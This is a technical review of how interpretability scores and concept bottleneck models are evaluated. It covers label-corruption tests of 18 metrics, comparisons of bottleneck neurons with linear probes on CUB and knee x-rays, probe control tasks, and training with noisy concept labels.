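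### Which of the 18 scores pass

Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests in eight settings with real units. Six used image models with data from Places365 (scenes), ImageNet (general photographs) and CUB, and two used versions of the language model GPT-2. They also simulated perfect units for concepts that ranged from being present in about half of the inputs to 1 in 10,000. The five scores that passed were correlation, F1, IoU, cosine similarity and NeuronEval's version of AUPRC.

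Accuracy failed both tests. Averaged over the eight settings, it fell for only 24% of units when labels were missing and for 70% when there were extra labels. Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of values, also failed both. For a rare concept, most of the ranked images are unrelated to the concept, and their order largely determines the correlation.

Recall, the usual AUC and the mean activation difference failed the missing labels test. The mean activation difference is the unit's average activation on images with the concept minus its average on images without it. When the concept is rare, deleting labels at random leaves this difference almost unchanged. Precision and NeuronEval's AUC failed the extra labels test.

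The usual AUPRC was borderline. Its averages were high, at 99% and 96%, but it failed in the simulation with a concept present in about half of the inputs. Doubling the number of "present" labels in that simulation labels nearly every input "present", so precision stays close to 1 at every threshold and AUPRC barely falls. WPMI, a weighted form of mutual information, was also borderline and passed or failed depending on its settings.

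F1 works because precision falls when labels are missing and recall falls when there are too many. Other pairs of metrics can work the same way. For example, the harmonic mean of the two versions of AUC passed both simulated tests, although each version alone fails one.

The choice of images can make a good scoring method unreliable. In work on language models, researchers often save effort by computing correlation on a sample that is half top-activating inputs and half random inputs. With 25 inputs of each kind, correlation fell for only 60% of units in the extra labels test, compared with over 99% without this oversampling. The sample contains too few inputs on which the unit is off, so it leaves out most of the wrong "present" labels, and correlation becomes more like precision.

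An average above 90% can also include a weak result in one setting. On the final-layer neurons of a Places365 model, F1 and IoU fell for only 57% of units when labels were missing. One possible cause is a threshold that leaves a unit on for far fewer images than have the label. Suppose 100 images have the label, and a unit is on for 5 of them and no others. Its F1 is 10/105, or 0.095. If half the labels are removed, about 2.5 of the 5 still match, and F1 averages around 5/55, or 0.091. That change is so small that whether a particular unit's score rises or falls is largely due to chance. F1 is therefore a safe choice only with a sensible threshold.

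### The tests on bottleneck neurons and probes

Two of the eight settings used CUB. The units were the 112 bottleneck neurons of a CBM trained with Koh and colleagues' code in one setting, and 112 linear probes on frozen activations from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, in the other. The percentages below are consistent with a total of 107 units of each kind, since the researchers set aside a few to choose the threshold. Each entry is the percentage of units whose score fell.

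| Score (NeuronEval's name, where different) | Bottleneck, labels missing | Bottleneck, extra labels | Probe, labels missing | Probe, extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| F1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| IoU | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 86.92 | 100 | 100 | 95.33 |
| Precision ("recall") | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Recall ("precision") | 38.32 | 100 | 43.93 | 100 |
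| Usual AUC ("inverse AUC") | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| NeuronEval's AUC | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90.65 |
| Usual AUPRC ("inverse AUPRC") | 100 | 93.46 | 100 | 73.83 |
| NeuronEval's AUPRC | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Correlation, F1, IoU and NeuronEval's AUPRC fell for every unit of both kinds. Precision never fell when labels were added, because extra "present" labels can only add matches among the images that turn the unit on. The recall figures of about 40% reflect chance rather than partial success. Random deletion leaves recall the same on average, but chance pushes it slightly down for some units and up for others.

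The usual AUPRC did noticeably worse on the probes. A unit unrelated to the concept has an AUPRC equal to the share of "present" labels, because FPR(*t*) in the formula of McDermott and colleagues then equals $P(a>t)$. Doubling the number of "present" labels doubles this floor. If the concept is common and the unit is weak, the higher floor can raise the score by more than the wrong labels lower it. Anyone who uses AUPRC to compare label sets of different sizes should therefore report the floor as well.

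Accuracy failed on some of the bottleneck neurons for a different reason. If a unit is off for most of the images labeled with a concept, deleting labels at random removes more disagreements than it creates, so accuracy rises. When computing a given score, Oikarinen and colleagues counted each unit as "on" for the same share of images. If a concept is more than twice as common as that share, even an excellent neuron is off for most of the labeled images. Their accuracy results on CUB therefore depend partly on the threshold, and might differ with a threshold of 0.5 on each neuron's probability.

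CUB is an easy case because its concepts are common. Koh and colleagues filtered out the rare attributes, so each remaining concept appears in at least about 5% of the images. For a perfect unit at 5%, accuracy falls by 0.025 and 0.05 in the two tests, respectively, which is 25 and 50 times the required drop. An ImageNet class covers only 0.1% of the images. When labels were missing on ImageNet, accuracy fell for none of the final-layer neurons, and the usual AUC fell for 21% of them. Success on CUB is therefore weak evidence that a score is safe to use for rare concepts, such as an uncommon finding in an x-ray.

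### Matching units to their concepts

A second evaluation by Oikarinen and colleagues asks whether a score can find the right concept for a unit when the answer is known. For a bottleneck neuron or a probe, the right concept is the one it was trained to predict. The method, which they call meta-AUPRC, has three steps:

1. Compute the score for every pair of a unit and a concept. With the CUB units, that makes about 12,000 pairs.
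2. Mark a pair as correct if the concept is the one the unit stands for. On CUB, that is 1 pair in 112.
3. Treat the scores as predictions of which pairs are correct, and compute the AUPRC of those predictions.

A meta-AUPRC of 1 means every correct pair scored higher than every incorrect one, even when the two pairs involve different units. Random scores give about 0.01 on CUB. The evaluation covered more than a million pairs across ten settings.

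Correlation had the highest average, 0.877, followed by cosine similarity at 0.867, NeuronEval's AUPRC at 0.841, and F1 and IoU, both at 0.814. Accuracy averaged 0.722 and Spearman correlation only 0.085. Some scores that failed a label test still came close to F1, such as recall at 0.804. Graded scores have an advantage here because a threshold discards information, and a single "on" share rarely suits every unit.

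Meta-AUPRC also depends on the units. If a probe for "black wing" responds equally to black backs, no score can separate the correct pair from the incorrect one. Overlapping concepts also make the task harder, because the labels for the colours of two neighbouring body parts may be nearly identical. Meta-AUPRC can therefore rank scores only when the units and concepts are held fixed. The separate values for the CUB bottleneck neurons and probes reflect both the scores and the units.

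### Cosine similarity and a constant shift

Cosine similarity passed both label tests and came second in the matching test, but it has a serious flaw. It is

$$\cos(a,c) = \frac{\sum_i a_i c_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2}},$$

which is the formula for correlation without subtracting the averages. Adding the same constant to all of a unit's activations changes nothing about which images it responds to, and the next layer of a network could cancel the constant with its own offset. Correlation stays the same, but cosine similarity does not.

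The perfect "black wing" unit described earlier outputs 1 for 50 photographs and 0 for the other 950. Its cosine similarity is 1 with its own labels and 0.24 with a concept present in 900 of the photographs, including those 50. Adding 1 to every activation changes the outputs to 2 and 1. The similarity with its own labels then falls to 0.42 and the similarity with the common concept rises to 0.93, so the unit appears to represent the common concept instead of black wings.

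Oikarinen and colleagues tried this on the CUB bottleneck neurons. Their table shows cosine similarity's meta-AUPRC falling from 0.8985 to 0.0443, while the other scores did not change. The accompanying text gives the fall as 99.07% to 0.93%, but the table's figures are the ones to use because the starting value matches their main results for the same neurons. The percentages in the text equal 106/107 and 1/107, which suggests that they come from counting units under some other measure. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend correlation instead of cosine similarity.

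The flaw also shows that passing the two label tests is necessary but not sufficient for a good score. Both tests change only the labels, so they can't reveal a problem that comes from the activations.

### How many images a score needs

A score can also mislead because the sample is too small. Yan and colleagues derived bounds on how far a measured score may lie from its true value, with a chosen probability 1 − δ. With *n* images and a share ρ that have the concept, the bounds for accuracy and AUC are

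$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)\,n}}.$$

For 1,000 images, 50 positives and 95% confidence, these bounds are about 0.04 and 0.20. The bound for recall has the same form as the one for accuracy, but *n* is the number of labeled images, so with 50 of them it is about 0.19. These are worst-case guarantees, and the typical error is smaller.

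Their simulations of a concept present in 1 of 1,000 images show the same pattern. Accuracy stabilized fastest as the number of images grew. AUC and recall were much noisier than precision and IoU because far fewer images had the concept than the 5% for which the unit was on. So for rare concepts, accuracy is the easiest score to measure precisely but one of the least informative. A study that replaces accuracy with recall or AUC needs enough images with the concept to make the change worthwhile, and should report how many it had.

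### Random errors and systematic errors

Errors in real descriptions are rarely random, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNet using real categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. They replaced the labels for a class with those of a broader category, or the labels for a category with those of its largest subclass. The five passing scores still fell for more than 90% of units, but some of the failing scores reacted differently than they had to random changes. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on images with the concept and the accuracy on images without it, fell for none of the units when the extra labels were random but for 65% when they came from real broader categories.

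That check covers labels that are too broad or too narrow, but errors in concept labels can also follow a pattern that a unit can learn. Suppose that 50 birds have black wings, 25 male and 25 female, and that the labels for all the females are missing. A unit that responds to every black wing gets an F1 of 0.667, while a unit that responds only to black-winged males gets a perfect 1. If the same number of labels had gone missing at random, the first unit would still get 0.667 and the second would get about 0.5. Systematic errors can therefore rank the worse unit first, whereas random errors only lower the better unit's score. The formula of Menon and colleagues doesn't correct for systematic errors either, because it assumes that errors don't depend on anything else in the image.

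The standard CUB labels contain errors of the second kind because they describe the species rather than the individual photograph. The perfect species lookup from *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* would therefore get the maximum on every score defined here, even if no unit responded to the concept it is named after.

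## Whether bottleneck neurons or linear probes match the labels better

In two studies that measured both kinds of unit, bottleneck neurons matched the concept labels considerably better than linear probes did. This result shows that bottlenecks are more faithful to human concepts only if the gap comes from the kind of unit and a higher score on these labels means better detection of the concept. Both assumptions are doubtful, especially on CUB.

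### The comparison of 2020

The claim goes back to Koh and colleagues, who asked whether a network must be trained on concept labels or whether researchers can recover the concepts afterwards from an ordinary network. They trained a standard model with the same architecture as their bottleneck models but no concept loss, then fitted a linear probe for each concept to the model's activations.

On the knee x-rays, both kinds of model used ResNet-18, a common image network, with the last 12 convolutional layers fine-tuned. Koh and colleagues fitted separate probes to the output of every block of the standard model and to the later layers that produce the severity grade. They reported the best probes, which read the output of the last block. On CUB they probed only the fully connected layer just before the species classifier.

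They measured the x-ray results by root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between prediction and label. Because they had rescaled every concept to a standard deviation of 1, a unit that always predicts the average grade has an RMSE of about 1. The bottleneck neurons had an RMSE of about 0.53 and the probes 0.68, so the neurons explained roughly 72% of the variation in the radiologists' grades and the probes 54%. The average correlation with the grades was 0.84 for the neurons and 0.72 for the probes. (A footnote puts the bottleneck correlations at 0.87 or higher, which would widen the gap.)

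On CUB, the bottleneck neurons disagreed with the labels on about 3% of image-concept pairs, and the probes disagreed on about 9%. The average F1 was 0.92 for the neurons and 0.77 for the probes. These gaps are much larger than the variation between training runs.

Koh and colleagues also fitted probes to a self-explaining neural network, which is designed to learn interpretable features without concept labels. On the x-rays, these probes had an RMSE of 0.68 too, so encouraging interpretability in general did not make the radiologists' concepts easier to predict from the network's features.

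They concluded that if researchers already know which concepts practitioners use, training on those concepts works better than trying to recover them later. They treated accurate probes as necessary but not sufficient for interpreting a finished network.

### The comparison of 2025

Oikarinen and colleagues trained a CBM and CLIP probes on CUB for their study of scores, which allows a second comparison. They fitted the probes with a binary cross-entropy loss and stopped early based on validation data. The CBM reached 96.75% concept accuracy and the probes 89.76%. The corresponding error rates, 3.3% and 10.2%, are close to those from 2020.

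| Study and data | Measure | Bottleneck neurons | Linear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues, x-rays | RMSE (lower is better) | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Koh and colleagues, x-rays | Correlation | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Koh and colleagues, CUB | Concept error (lower is better) | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Koh and colleagues, CUB | F1 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Oikarinen and colleagues, CUB | Concept accuracy | 96.75% | 89.76% |
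| Oikarinen and colleagues, CUB | Meta-AUPRC, using correlation | 0.888 | 0.468 |

The last row comes from the matching test, which checks whether a score is higher for each unit's own concept than for all the wrong pairings. The bottleneck neurons had the higher value under every score that Oikarinen and colleagues tried, at 1.9 to 3.7 times the value for the linear probes. But the researchers built the test to rank scores with the units held fixed, so using it to rank units is the reader's own inference, and the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

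Suppose the labels for "black wing" and "black back" have a correlation of 0.8. A perfect "black wing" unit then has a correlation of 1 with its own label and 0.8 with the "black back" label. If a "yellow belly" unit has a correlation of 0.7 with its own label, that correct pair ranks below the incorrect pair of the "black wing" unit and the "black back" label, and meta-AUPRC falls even though each unit still matches its own label best. Moderate noise in the probes can therefore lower meta-AUPRC a great deal when many labels are correlated, as they are on CUB, so the drop from 0.888 to 0.468 doesn't mean that the probes are half as faithful.

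It is also not certain which labels Oikarinen and colleagues used for the probes in this test. Their description of the set-up lists the dataset's own labels, but the heading of the results column lists labels from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. The heading may be a copying error, since the neighbouring columns of the tables alternate between the two label sources. If the heading is correct, the probes were tested against surrogate labels and the bottleneck neurons against human ones, so the two values are not comparable. The accuracy figures don't depend on which labels were used here.

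### Bottleneck neurons had features trained for the purpose

A bottleneck neuron is usually itself a linear readout of the backbone's activations. The difference is that training on concept labels also changes the activations. Let θ stand for the weights of the backbone and $\theta_0$ for the values at which a probe finds them frozen. For the same training images,

$$\min_{\theta,\,v,\,b}\; \sum_i L_C\big(\sigma(v\cdot z_\theta(x_i)+b),\,c_i\big) \;\le\; \min_{v,\,b}\; \sum_i L_C\big(\sigma(v\cdot z_{\theta_0}(x_i)+b),\,c_i\big),$$

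because anyone minimising the left side could always keep $\theta = \theta_0$. A bottleneck trained on concepts alone can thus fit the training labels at least as well as a probe of the same form. The inequality doesn't guarantee an advantage on new images, but with thousands of labeled photographs an advantage is hardly surprising.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* that many recent CBMs compute concept scores with a purely linear map from image features. If those features are frozen, the bottleneck differs from a set of linear probes only in its training targets and fitting procedure. Tapli and colleagues recommend a two-layer concept encoder with a nonlinearity between the layers. A CBM with this encoder might match labels better than a linear probe simply because it can express more functions.

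The 2025 comparison also used different backbones, a network fine-tuned on birds for the CBM and unmodified CLIP for the probes. Results within a single CBM design suggest that this matters. In *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), versions built on Inception-v3 had an F1 on CUB roughly 5–10% higher than those built on ResNet-50 or a vision transformer. A frozen CLIP backbone of the same type that Oikarinen and colleagues probed also underperformed. The paper's explanation is that subtle attributes such as beak shape require supervised fine-tuning.

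The loss may also have differed. Koh and colleagues gave extra weight to the rarer "present" labels when training their CUB models, while Oikarinen and colleagues mention no such weighting for their probes. This weighting raises a unit's outputs, so it can change accuracy and F1 at a fixed threshold even if the ranking of the photographs stays the same.

The 2020 comparison is cleaner because Koh and colleagues used the same architecture for both models and fine-tuned both. On CUB, however, they appear to have probed a layer of the standard model that had only as many units as there were concepts. If so, each probe took as input 112 activations trained to classify species, whereas each bottleneck neuron took the 2,048 outputs of Inception-v3. Probing the 2,048-unit layer instead might have given a smaller gap.

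The x-ray comparison avoids this problem because Koh and colleagues searched all the blocks for the best probe. Its labels also vary between knees with the same overall grade. The comparison is the strongest evidence that concept supervision during training improves agreement with experts, but it can't show whether the improvement comes from the bottleneck or from the training of the features.

Another of Koh and colleagues' models could have separated the effect of the concept loss from that of the bottleneck. They trained a network with a concept loss on its last layer but gave the species classifier that layer's full activations, with no bottleneck. It had the lowest species error of all their CUB models, at 16.2%. They left it out of their table of concept errors, so we don't know whether its concept predictions were as good as the bottleneck's.

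Other design choices can change concept accuracy by more than the gap between bottlenecks and probes. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, a ResNet50 reached 95.8% on class-level labels with a separate feature vector for each concept, but 82.5% with one vector shared by all concepts. Sharing lowers accuracy unusually sharply in that design because the scores are cosine similarities, and one vector can't point in several directions at once. In another version, which scored concepts from small image patches, adding the species loss lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. The lower figure is well below the accuracy of the probes in either study, so using a bottleneck doesn't guarantee a good match to the labels.

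Comparisons among CBMs often keep the backbone fixed. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, for example, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) test their model against twelve other CBMs on CLIP features. A comparison between CBMs and probes is relevant here only if the probe predicts concepts. In the paper by Tapli and colleagues, the "linear probe" predicts the class directly from the image features, so the gap they describe between CBMs and probes is in task accuracy, not in agreement with concept labels.

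### The accuracy of always answering "absent"

The baseline for judging 89.76% or 96.75% is the accuracy of a unit that always answers "absent" on CUB. Koh and colleagues report an average class imbalance of about 1:9, which would put that baseline at about 90%. The probes in both studies would then be no better than a constant answer.

Their other figures show that this can't be right. If *e* is the share of wrong answers, the definition of F1 gives the share of true positives:

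$$\frac{TP}{n} = \frac{F_1\, e}{2(1-F_1)}.$$

Given their F1 scores and error rates *e*, the "present" labels that were correctly detected make up about 20% of all labels for the bottleneck neurons (F1 = 0.92, *e* = 0.034) and about 16% for the probes (F1 = 0.77, *e* = 0.093). If half of all errors are missed "present" labels, adding these brings the total share of "present" labels to about 21% based on the neurons and 20% based on the probes. These figures are approximate because the calculation treats an average over concepts as if it came from pooled counts. They imply that about 22 of the 112 concepts are present in a typical bird, a little under one for each of the 28 attribute groups, which is plausible.

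Always answering "absent" therefore scores about 80%. The two figures can both be correct if 1:9 is an average of the ratios for individual concepts. For example, if one concept is present in 6% of photographs and another in 34%, the average is 20%, but their ratios of absences to presences are 15.7 and 1.9, which average almost 9.

A constant answer is 80% accurate. Compared with that baseline, the 2025 probes make about half as many errors and the CBM about one sixth as many. So the probes detect something, but the gap between them and the CBM is wider than two accuracies around 90% suggest. F1 gives the same impression without correcting for the baseline, since a unit that always answers "absent" has an F1 of zero.

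For this reason, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) reject accuracy as a metric for unbalanced concepts in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* and average the AUC over concepts instead.

### How far species recognition alone would go

The standard model of Koh and colleagues predicted the right species for 82.5% of the test birds. If a researcher used only these predictions to look up the class-level concept labels, the concept accuracy would be 1 − 0.175*d*, where *d* is again the average share of labels on which confused species differ. This figure can be compared with the probes' accuracy on the same labels.

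If a fifth of the labels are "present", *d* is at most about 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 for two species picked at random. Species that a model confuses are normally more alike than a random pair, so the lookup would reach at least about 94%. With *d* = 0.2 it would reach 96.5%, the same as the bottleneck neurons. The linear probes on this network reached only 91%.

So the network contained enough information to match the labels almost as well as a bottleneck does, but linear probes on that layer could not extract it. A lookup table would have closed most of the gap without detecting concepts such as wing colour, and that would not make it more faithful to the concepts than the probes. The bottleneck's lead over the probes on CUB's class-level labels is therefore not evidence of better concept detection. This argument doesn't apply to the x-rays, where knees with the same severity grade have different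 concept labels.

### The same CBM under two sets of labels

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* trained and tested CBMs once on the class-level labels and once on the workers' answers for each photograph, with the same 112 concepts, photographs and architectures. The table also includes a concept embedding model (CEM) and a CBM that can use only small image patches to score each concept.

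| Model | Accuracy, class-level | Accuracy, instance-level | AUC, class-level | AUC, instance-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 94.8% | 80.2% | 89.4% | 64.0% |
| CEM | 94.9% | 79.8% | 90.2% | 66.6% |
| Patch-based CBM | 90.4% | 74.8% | 83.2% | 70.2% |

Changing the labels lowers the ordinary CBM's accuracy by 14.6 points, twice the gap between the CBM and the probes in 2025. Its AUC falls by 25 points to 64%, compared with 50% for guessing.

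Some of the drop comes from the workers' mistakes. If label errors are random and the error rates among "present" and "absent" labels add up to 0.4, a measured AUC of 64% corresponds to 73% on clean labels by the formula of Menon and colleagues. The real error rates are unknown, and errors in describing birds are unlikely to be random, so this only illustrates how much label noise could lower the measured AUC.

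The CBM's accuracy of 80.2% falls in the narrow range between two baselines. Always answering "absent" would score about 75%, because the workers marked concepts as present in roughly a quarter of all pairs, somewhat more often than the class-level labels do. A perfect species lookup would score 82%, because the class-level labels agree with the workers' answers that often. Consistent with this, the audit found that CBMs trained on class-level labels matched the workers' answers on 81% of pairs, slightly more often than CBMs trained on those answers did.

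Accuracy and AUC also rank the three models differently. On instance-level labels, the patch-based CBM has the highest AUC, meaning it orders the photographs best, but its yes-or-no answers have the lowest accuracy, about the same as giving a constant answer. Someone comparing units by accuracy alone might pick the wrong one.

Neither Koh and colleagues nor Oikarinen and colleagues report how well their CUB probes match the workers' answers. The probes could lose less accuracy than the CBM if they relied less on the species, or they could lose just as much.

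### What a probe's accuracy says about the network

A probe's accuracy depends on both the network's activations and the classifier fitted to them. A probe may score well because the network represents the concept, or because the probe learned to compute it from other information. It may score poorly because the network doesn't represent the concept, or because the probe is too simple or reads the wrong layer.

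The standard check for a probe that is too powerful is a control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They studied probes that predict grammatical properties, such as the part of speech, from a language model's activations. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A network has no reason to represent these arbitrary labels, so a probe can predict them only by learning which word goes with which label. The difference

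$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

shows how much of the probe's success goes beyond such memorisation. Linear probes and small neural networks had similar accuracy on parts of speech, but the neural networks did much better on the random labels and so had much lower selectivity.

On CUB, the species takes the place of the word. A researcher could invent an attribute and assign it at random to as many of the 200 species as have "black wing". Every photograph would then get its species' label. If a probe predicts "black wing" with 90% accuracy and the invented attribute with 88%, most of its success can be attributed to recognising species. The two attributes should be equally common because a probe could more easily score well on a rarer one by always answering "absent". Labelling each photograph at random would not work as a control,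 since the probe could learn nothing from those labels that applies to the test images.

A linear probe can be powerful enough for this kind of memorisation. A flat boundary can separate *n* points in *m* dimensions into any two groups if *n* is at most *m* + 1 and the points are in general position. CLIP's image embedding has 512 dimensions, so a linear probe could separate the average embeddings of 200 species into any two groups. Its accuracy on actual photographs depends on how tightly each species' embeddings cluster around their average. A probe that reads only 112 activations is not guaranteed to be able to separate the species in this way, which may partly explain its lower accuracy on class-level labels.

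Bottleneck neurons need the control as much as probes do. One could train a CBM on 112 invented attributes and measure how well its neurons predict them on new photographs. Their accuracy would probably be high, because fine-tuned networks classify most of these species correctly. By the lookup calculation, a model with 80% species accuracy could predict the invented attributes with about 94% accuracy. Bottleneck neurons could therefore have lower selectivity than probes on CUB, even though their accuracy is higher.

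A different check shows whether a probe is too weak. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* used logistic regression to predict the species from a CEM's concept scores, then did the same from the CEM's internal vectors. With instance-level labels, logistic regression on the vectors reached 68.6%, compared with 67.5% for the model's own classifier. With class-level labels, it reached 75.0%, compared with 76.9%. Since logistic regression recovered nearly all of the model's performance from the vectors, its lower results on the concept scores are unlikely to be due to poor fitting. The concept probes of 2020 and 2025 would need a similar check before their errors could be taken as evidence that information is missing from the network.

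### An experiment that would separate the causes

To isolate the effect of the bottleneck, a study would have to use one backbone, one set of training photographs and one set of concept labels for every unit. Five versions would cover the main possibilities:

| Training of the backbone | Concept unit | Input to the species classifier |
|---|---|---|
| General pretraining only | Linear probe | Backbone activations |
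| Species labels | Linear probe | Backbone activations |
| Concept labels | Bottleneck neuron | Concept scores |
| Concept and species labels | Linear concept output | Backbone activations |
| Concept and species labels | Bottleneck neuron | Concept scores |

All the concept units should be linear, take input from layers of the same size and use the same loss weights. If bottleneck neurons beat linear concept outputs when the backbone is trained on both concept and species labels, the bottleneck improves the match. If the two match the labels equally well and both beat probes on a backbone trained only on species, the benefit comes from training the features on concepts, and a model without a bottleneck could get it too. As a check, a new probe fitted to the backbone of a trained CBM should do about as well as the CBM's own neurons. A large difference would suggest that the fitting procedure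 is responsible.

The test photographs should show species that were absent from training, so that a unit can't predict the concepts by recognising a memorised species. Several people should label each photograph for what they can see in it, to let researchers estimate how much of the remaining error comes from the annotators. Results should include correlation, F1 and AUC, the accuracy of always answering "absent" for comparison, and the same scores for invented attributes on familiar species. If the bottleneck's advantage shrank sharply on unfamiliar species, most of the gap reported on CUB would be due to species recognition.

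## Training with corrupted or missing concept labels

The standard bird and x-ray labels contain majority votes and assumed zeros, so bottleneck neurons and probes both learn from labels that are partly wrong. The label tests described earlier changed the labels only for scoring. In the studies below, researchers damage or replace the labels that a unit learns from. The damage can take four forms:

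- random flips, where each label switches between "present" and "absent" with the same probability, whatever the photograph shows;
- systematic errors, which depend on the photograph, as when an annotator marks "boat" wherever there is water;
- missing labels, where some photographs have a label for the concept and others do not;
- withheld concepts, which have no label on any photograph while the network trains.

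### Random flips in concept bottleneck models

*An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, Mun and colleagues, 2025) used the CBM design of Koh and colleagues on CUB and Animals with Attributes 2, and flipped each concept label with a probability of up to 40%. Most of its experiments used independent training, in which the species classifier *f* also learns from the flipped labels. The table gives concept accuracy on CUB, in percent. The energy-based CBM is a variant that learns how well an image, a set of concepts and a species fit together.

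| Model | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, independent training | 96.5 | 93.8 | 91.6 | 89.1 | 85.4 |
| CBM, joint training | 92.4 | 85.9 | 78.4 | 67.6 | 57.3 |
| CEM | 94.7 | 87.6 | 79.2 | 69.8 | 60.0 |
| Energy-based CBM | 96.4 | 95.7 | 93.5 | 90.2 | 85.7 |

Always predicting "absent" is correct for about 80% of CUB's labels. At 40% label noise, the independently trained CBM exceeds this baseline by only five percentage points, and the joint model and the CEM fall far below it. The CEM's accuracy almost equals the share of training labels that stayed correct, which is roughly what a model would score if it memorised the noisy labels and gave each test photograph the labels of the most similar training photograph. The energy-based CBM lost much less accuracy, but it also had a larger backbone, so the results don't show whether the energy-based design or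 the backbone was responsible.

Joint training can hide the damage because it rewards leakage. On the animal dataset, the joint model's task accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 81.7% at 40% noise, while its concept accuracy fell from 77.8% to 57.4%.

Independent training doesn't reward leakage, and its task accuracy on CUB fell from 74.3% to 50.4% at 20% noise and 4.0% at 40%. Park and colleagues measured how much *f* contributed to this loss by giving it the true concepts at test time. After training with 20% noise, *f* then classified 95.7% of the birds correctly, so most of the loss at that level came from wrong concept predictions. After training with 40% noise, it classified only 53.1% correctly, so *f* itself had also learned poorly.

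### Which concepts suffer most

Uniform flips reduced accuracy much more for some concepts than for others. Park and colleagues call a concept "susceptible" for a species if its accuracy drops by more than the average, and about 23% of the concepts were susceptible for Le Conte's sparrow. At 40% noise, accuracy was 39.6% on the susceptible concepts and 98.6% on the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most weight in the clean species classifier were all susceptible. This helps explain why a modest fall in concept accuracy can make species predictions much worse.

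Park and colleagues suspect that the susceptible concepts are more ambiguous. A simpler explanation may be that noise mainly makes units miss concepts, so the susceptible concepts for a species are largely the ones it has. About a fifth of CUB's labels are "present", which is close to the susceptible share. Under this explanation, the units would be right on nearly every "absent" label but find only about 40% of the "present" ones, giving an F1 of roughly 0.55 despite an accuracy of 85.4%.

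Rare concepts are especially exposed. If a share *q* of the photographs show the concept and a share γ of the labels flip, the new share of "present" labels is

$$q(1-\gamma) + (1-q)\gamma.$$

If a concept appears in 5% of the photographs and each label has a 40% chance of being flipped, 41% of the photographs will be labeled "present". Only 3% of all photographs will be correctly labeled "present", so about 93% of those with that label don't show the concept.

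### Two proposed remedies

The first remedy of Park and colleagues is sharpness-aware minimisation, an existing training method that looks for weights *w* whose neighbours also have a low loss:

$$\min_w \max_{\lVert \varepsilon \rVert \le \rho} L(w+\varepsilon).$$

A network that fits individual wrong labels tends to need finely tuned weights, which this objective penalises. At 20% noise, it raised accuracy on the susceptible concepts from 66.5% to 70.3% and task accuracy from 50.4% to 54.2%. Task accuracy rose more without added noise, from 74.3% to 79.0%, and by only one point at 40% noise. The method seems to improve training in general and to keep part of that benefit when labels are bad.

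In the second remedy, a person corrects the most uncertain concept predictions at test time. With ordinary training and 20% noise, five corrections per bird raised task accuracy from 50.3% to 71.2%. Ten corrections combined with sharpness-aware training gave 85.1%. At 40% noise, the same combination reached only 12.4%. These corrections improve the final answer but do not make the units more faithful.

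Park and colleagues also tried less uniform corruption, such as shuffling labels within a group of concepts like wing colour. The results were similar, though concept accuracy fell slightly more at high noise.

### A loss that treats labels as preferences

Cross-entropy treats every label as correct. In *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume only that a label is better than the model's own guess. They point out that even perfect annotations can become wrong during training, because the usual random crops can cut the wing out of an image still labeled "black wing".

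Their loss adapts direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For each photograph *x* and concept, the model draws a guess *c′* from its own predicted probabilities π. The loss then compares the guess with the label *c*:

$$L_{\text{CPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \log\frac{\pi(c \mid x)}{\pi_0(c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(c' \mid x)}{\pi_0(c' \mid x)} \right).$$

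Here $\pi_0$ is a prior, which they set to be uniform in most experiments, so it cancels. If the guess equals the label, the two logarithms also cancel and the model learns nothing from that label. If they differ, the expression reduces to −log π(*c*|*x*), which is ordinary cross-entropy. A disagreement happens with probability 1 − π(*c*|*x*). Writing π for the probability that the model gives to the label, the average push on the unit's raw score is therefore

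$$(1-\pi)^2 \quad\text{instead of}\quad 1-\pi.$$

Cross-entropy always moves a model's prediction toward the label, even when the label is wrong. Penaloza and colleagues use an objective that skips the update if the model predicts the same wrong value, and they prove that label noise changes this objective's gradient less than it changes the cross-entropy gradient.

That theorem is weaker than it seems, because halving cross-entropy would also satisfy it. Halving shrinks every gradient but leaves the best weights unchanged. The new loss also does little to discount a label to which the model assigns a low probability. When the model gives a wrong label a probability of 0.1, the push toward that label falls only from 0.9 to 0.81, whereas the push toward a correct label given 0.9 falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The loss mainly removes the pressure to make a good prediction certain. With 20% of labels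 flipped, cross-entropy favours an output of 0.8 for a clear case, while the pushes under the new loss balance at about 0.67. Both outputs are above 0.5, so the predicted label is still correct.

Penaloza and colleagues used joint training, where smaller concept gradients could help by making the model less likely to memorise wrong labels. Smaller concept gradients also give the species loss more influence, which might account for some of the gain in task accuracy.

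Penaloza and colleagues tested the new loss by flipping each training label with probability *p* from 0.1 to 0.4 on CUB, Animals with Attributes 2 and CelebA, a face dataset for which they used six concepts. CBMs trained with cross-entropy lost much of their task accuracy and AUC, except on Animals with Attributes 2. Those trained with the new loss kept more of both, though they responded less well to corrected concepts at *p* = 0.4.

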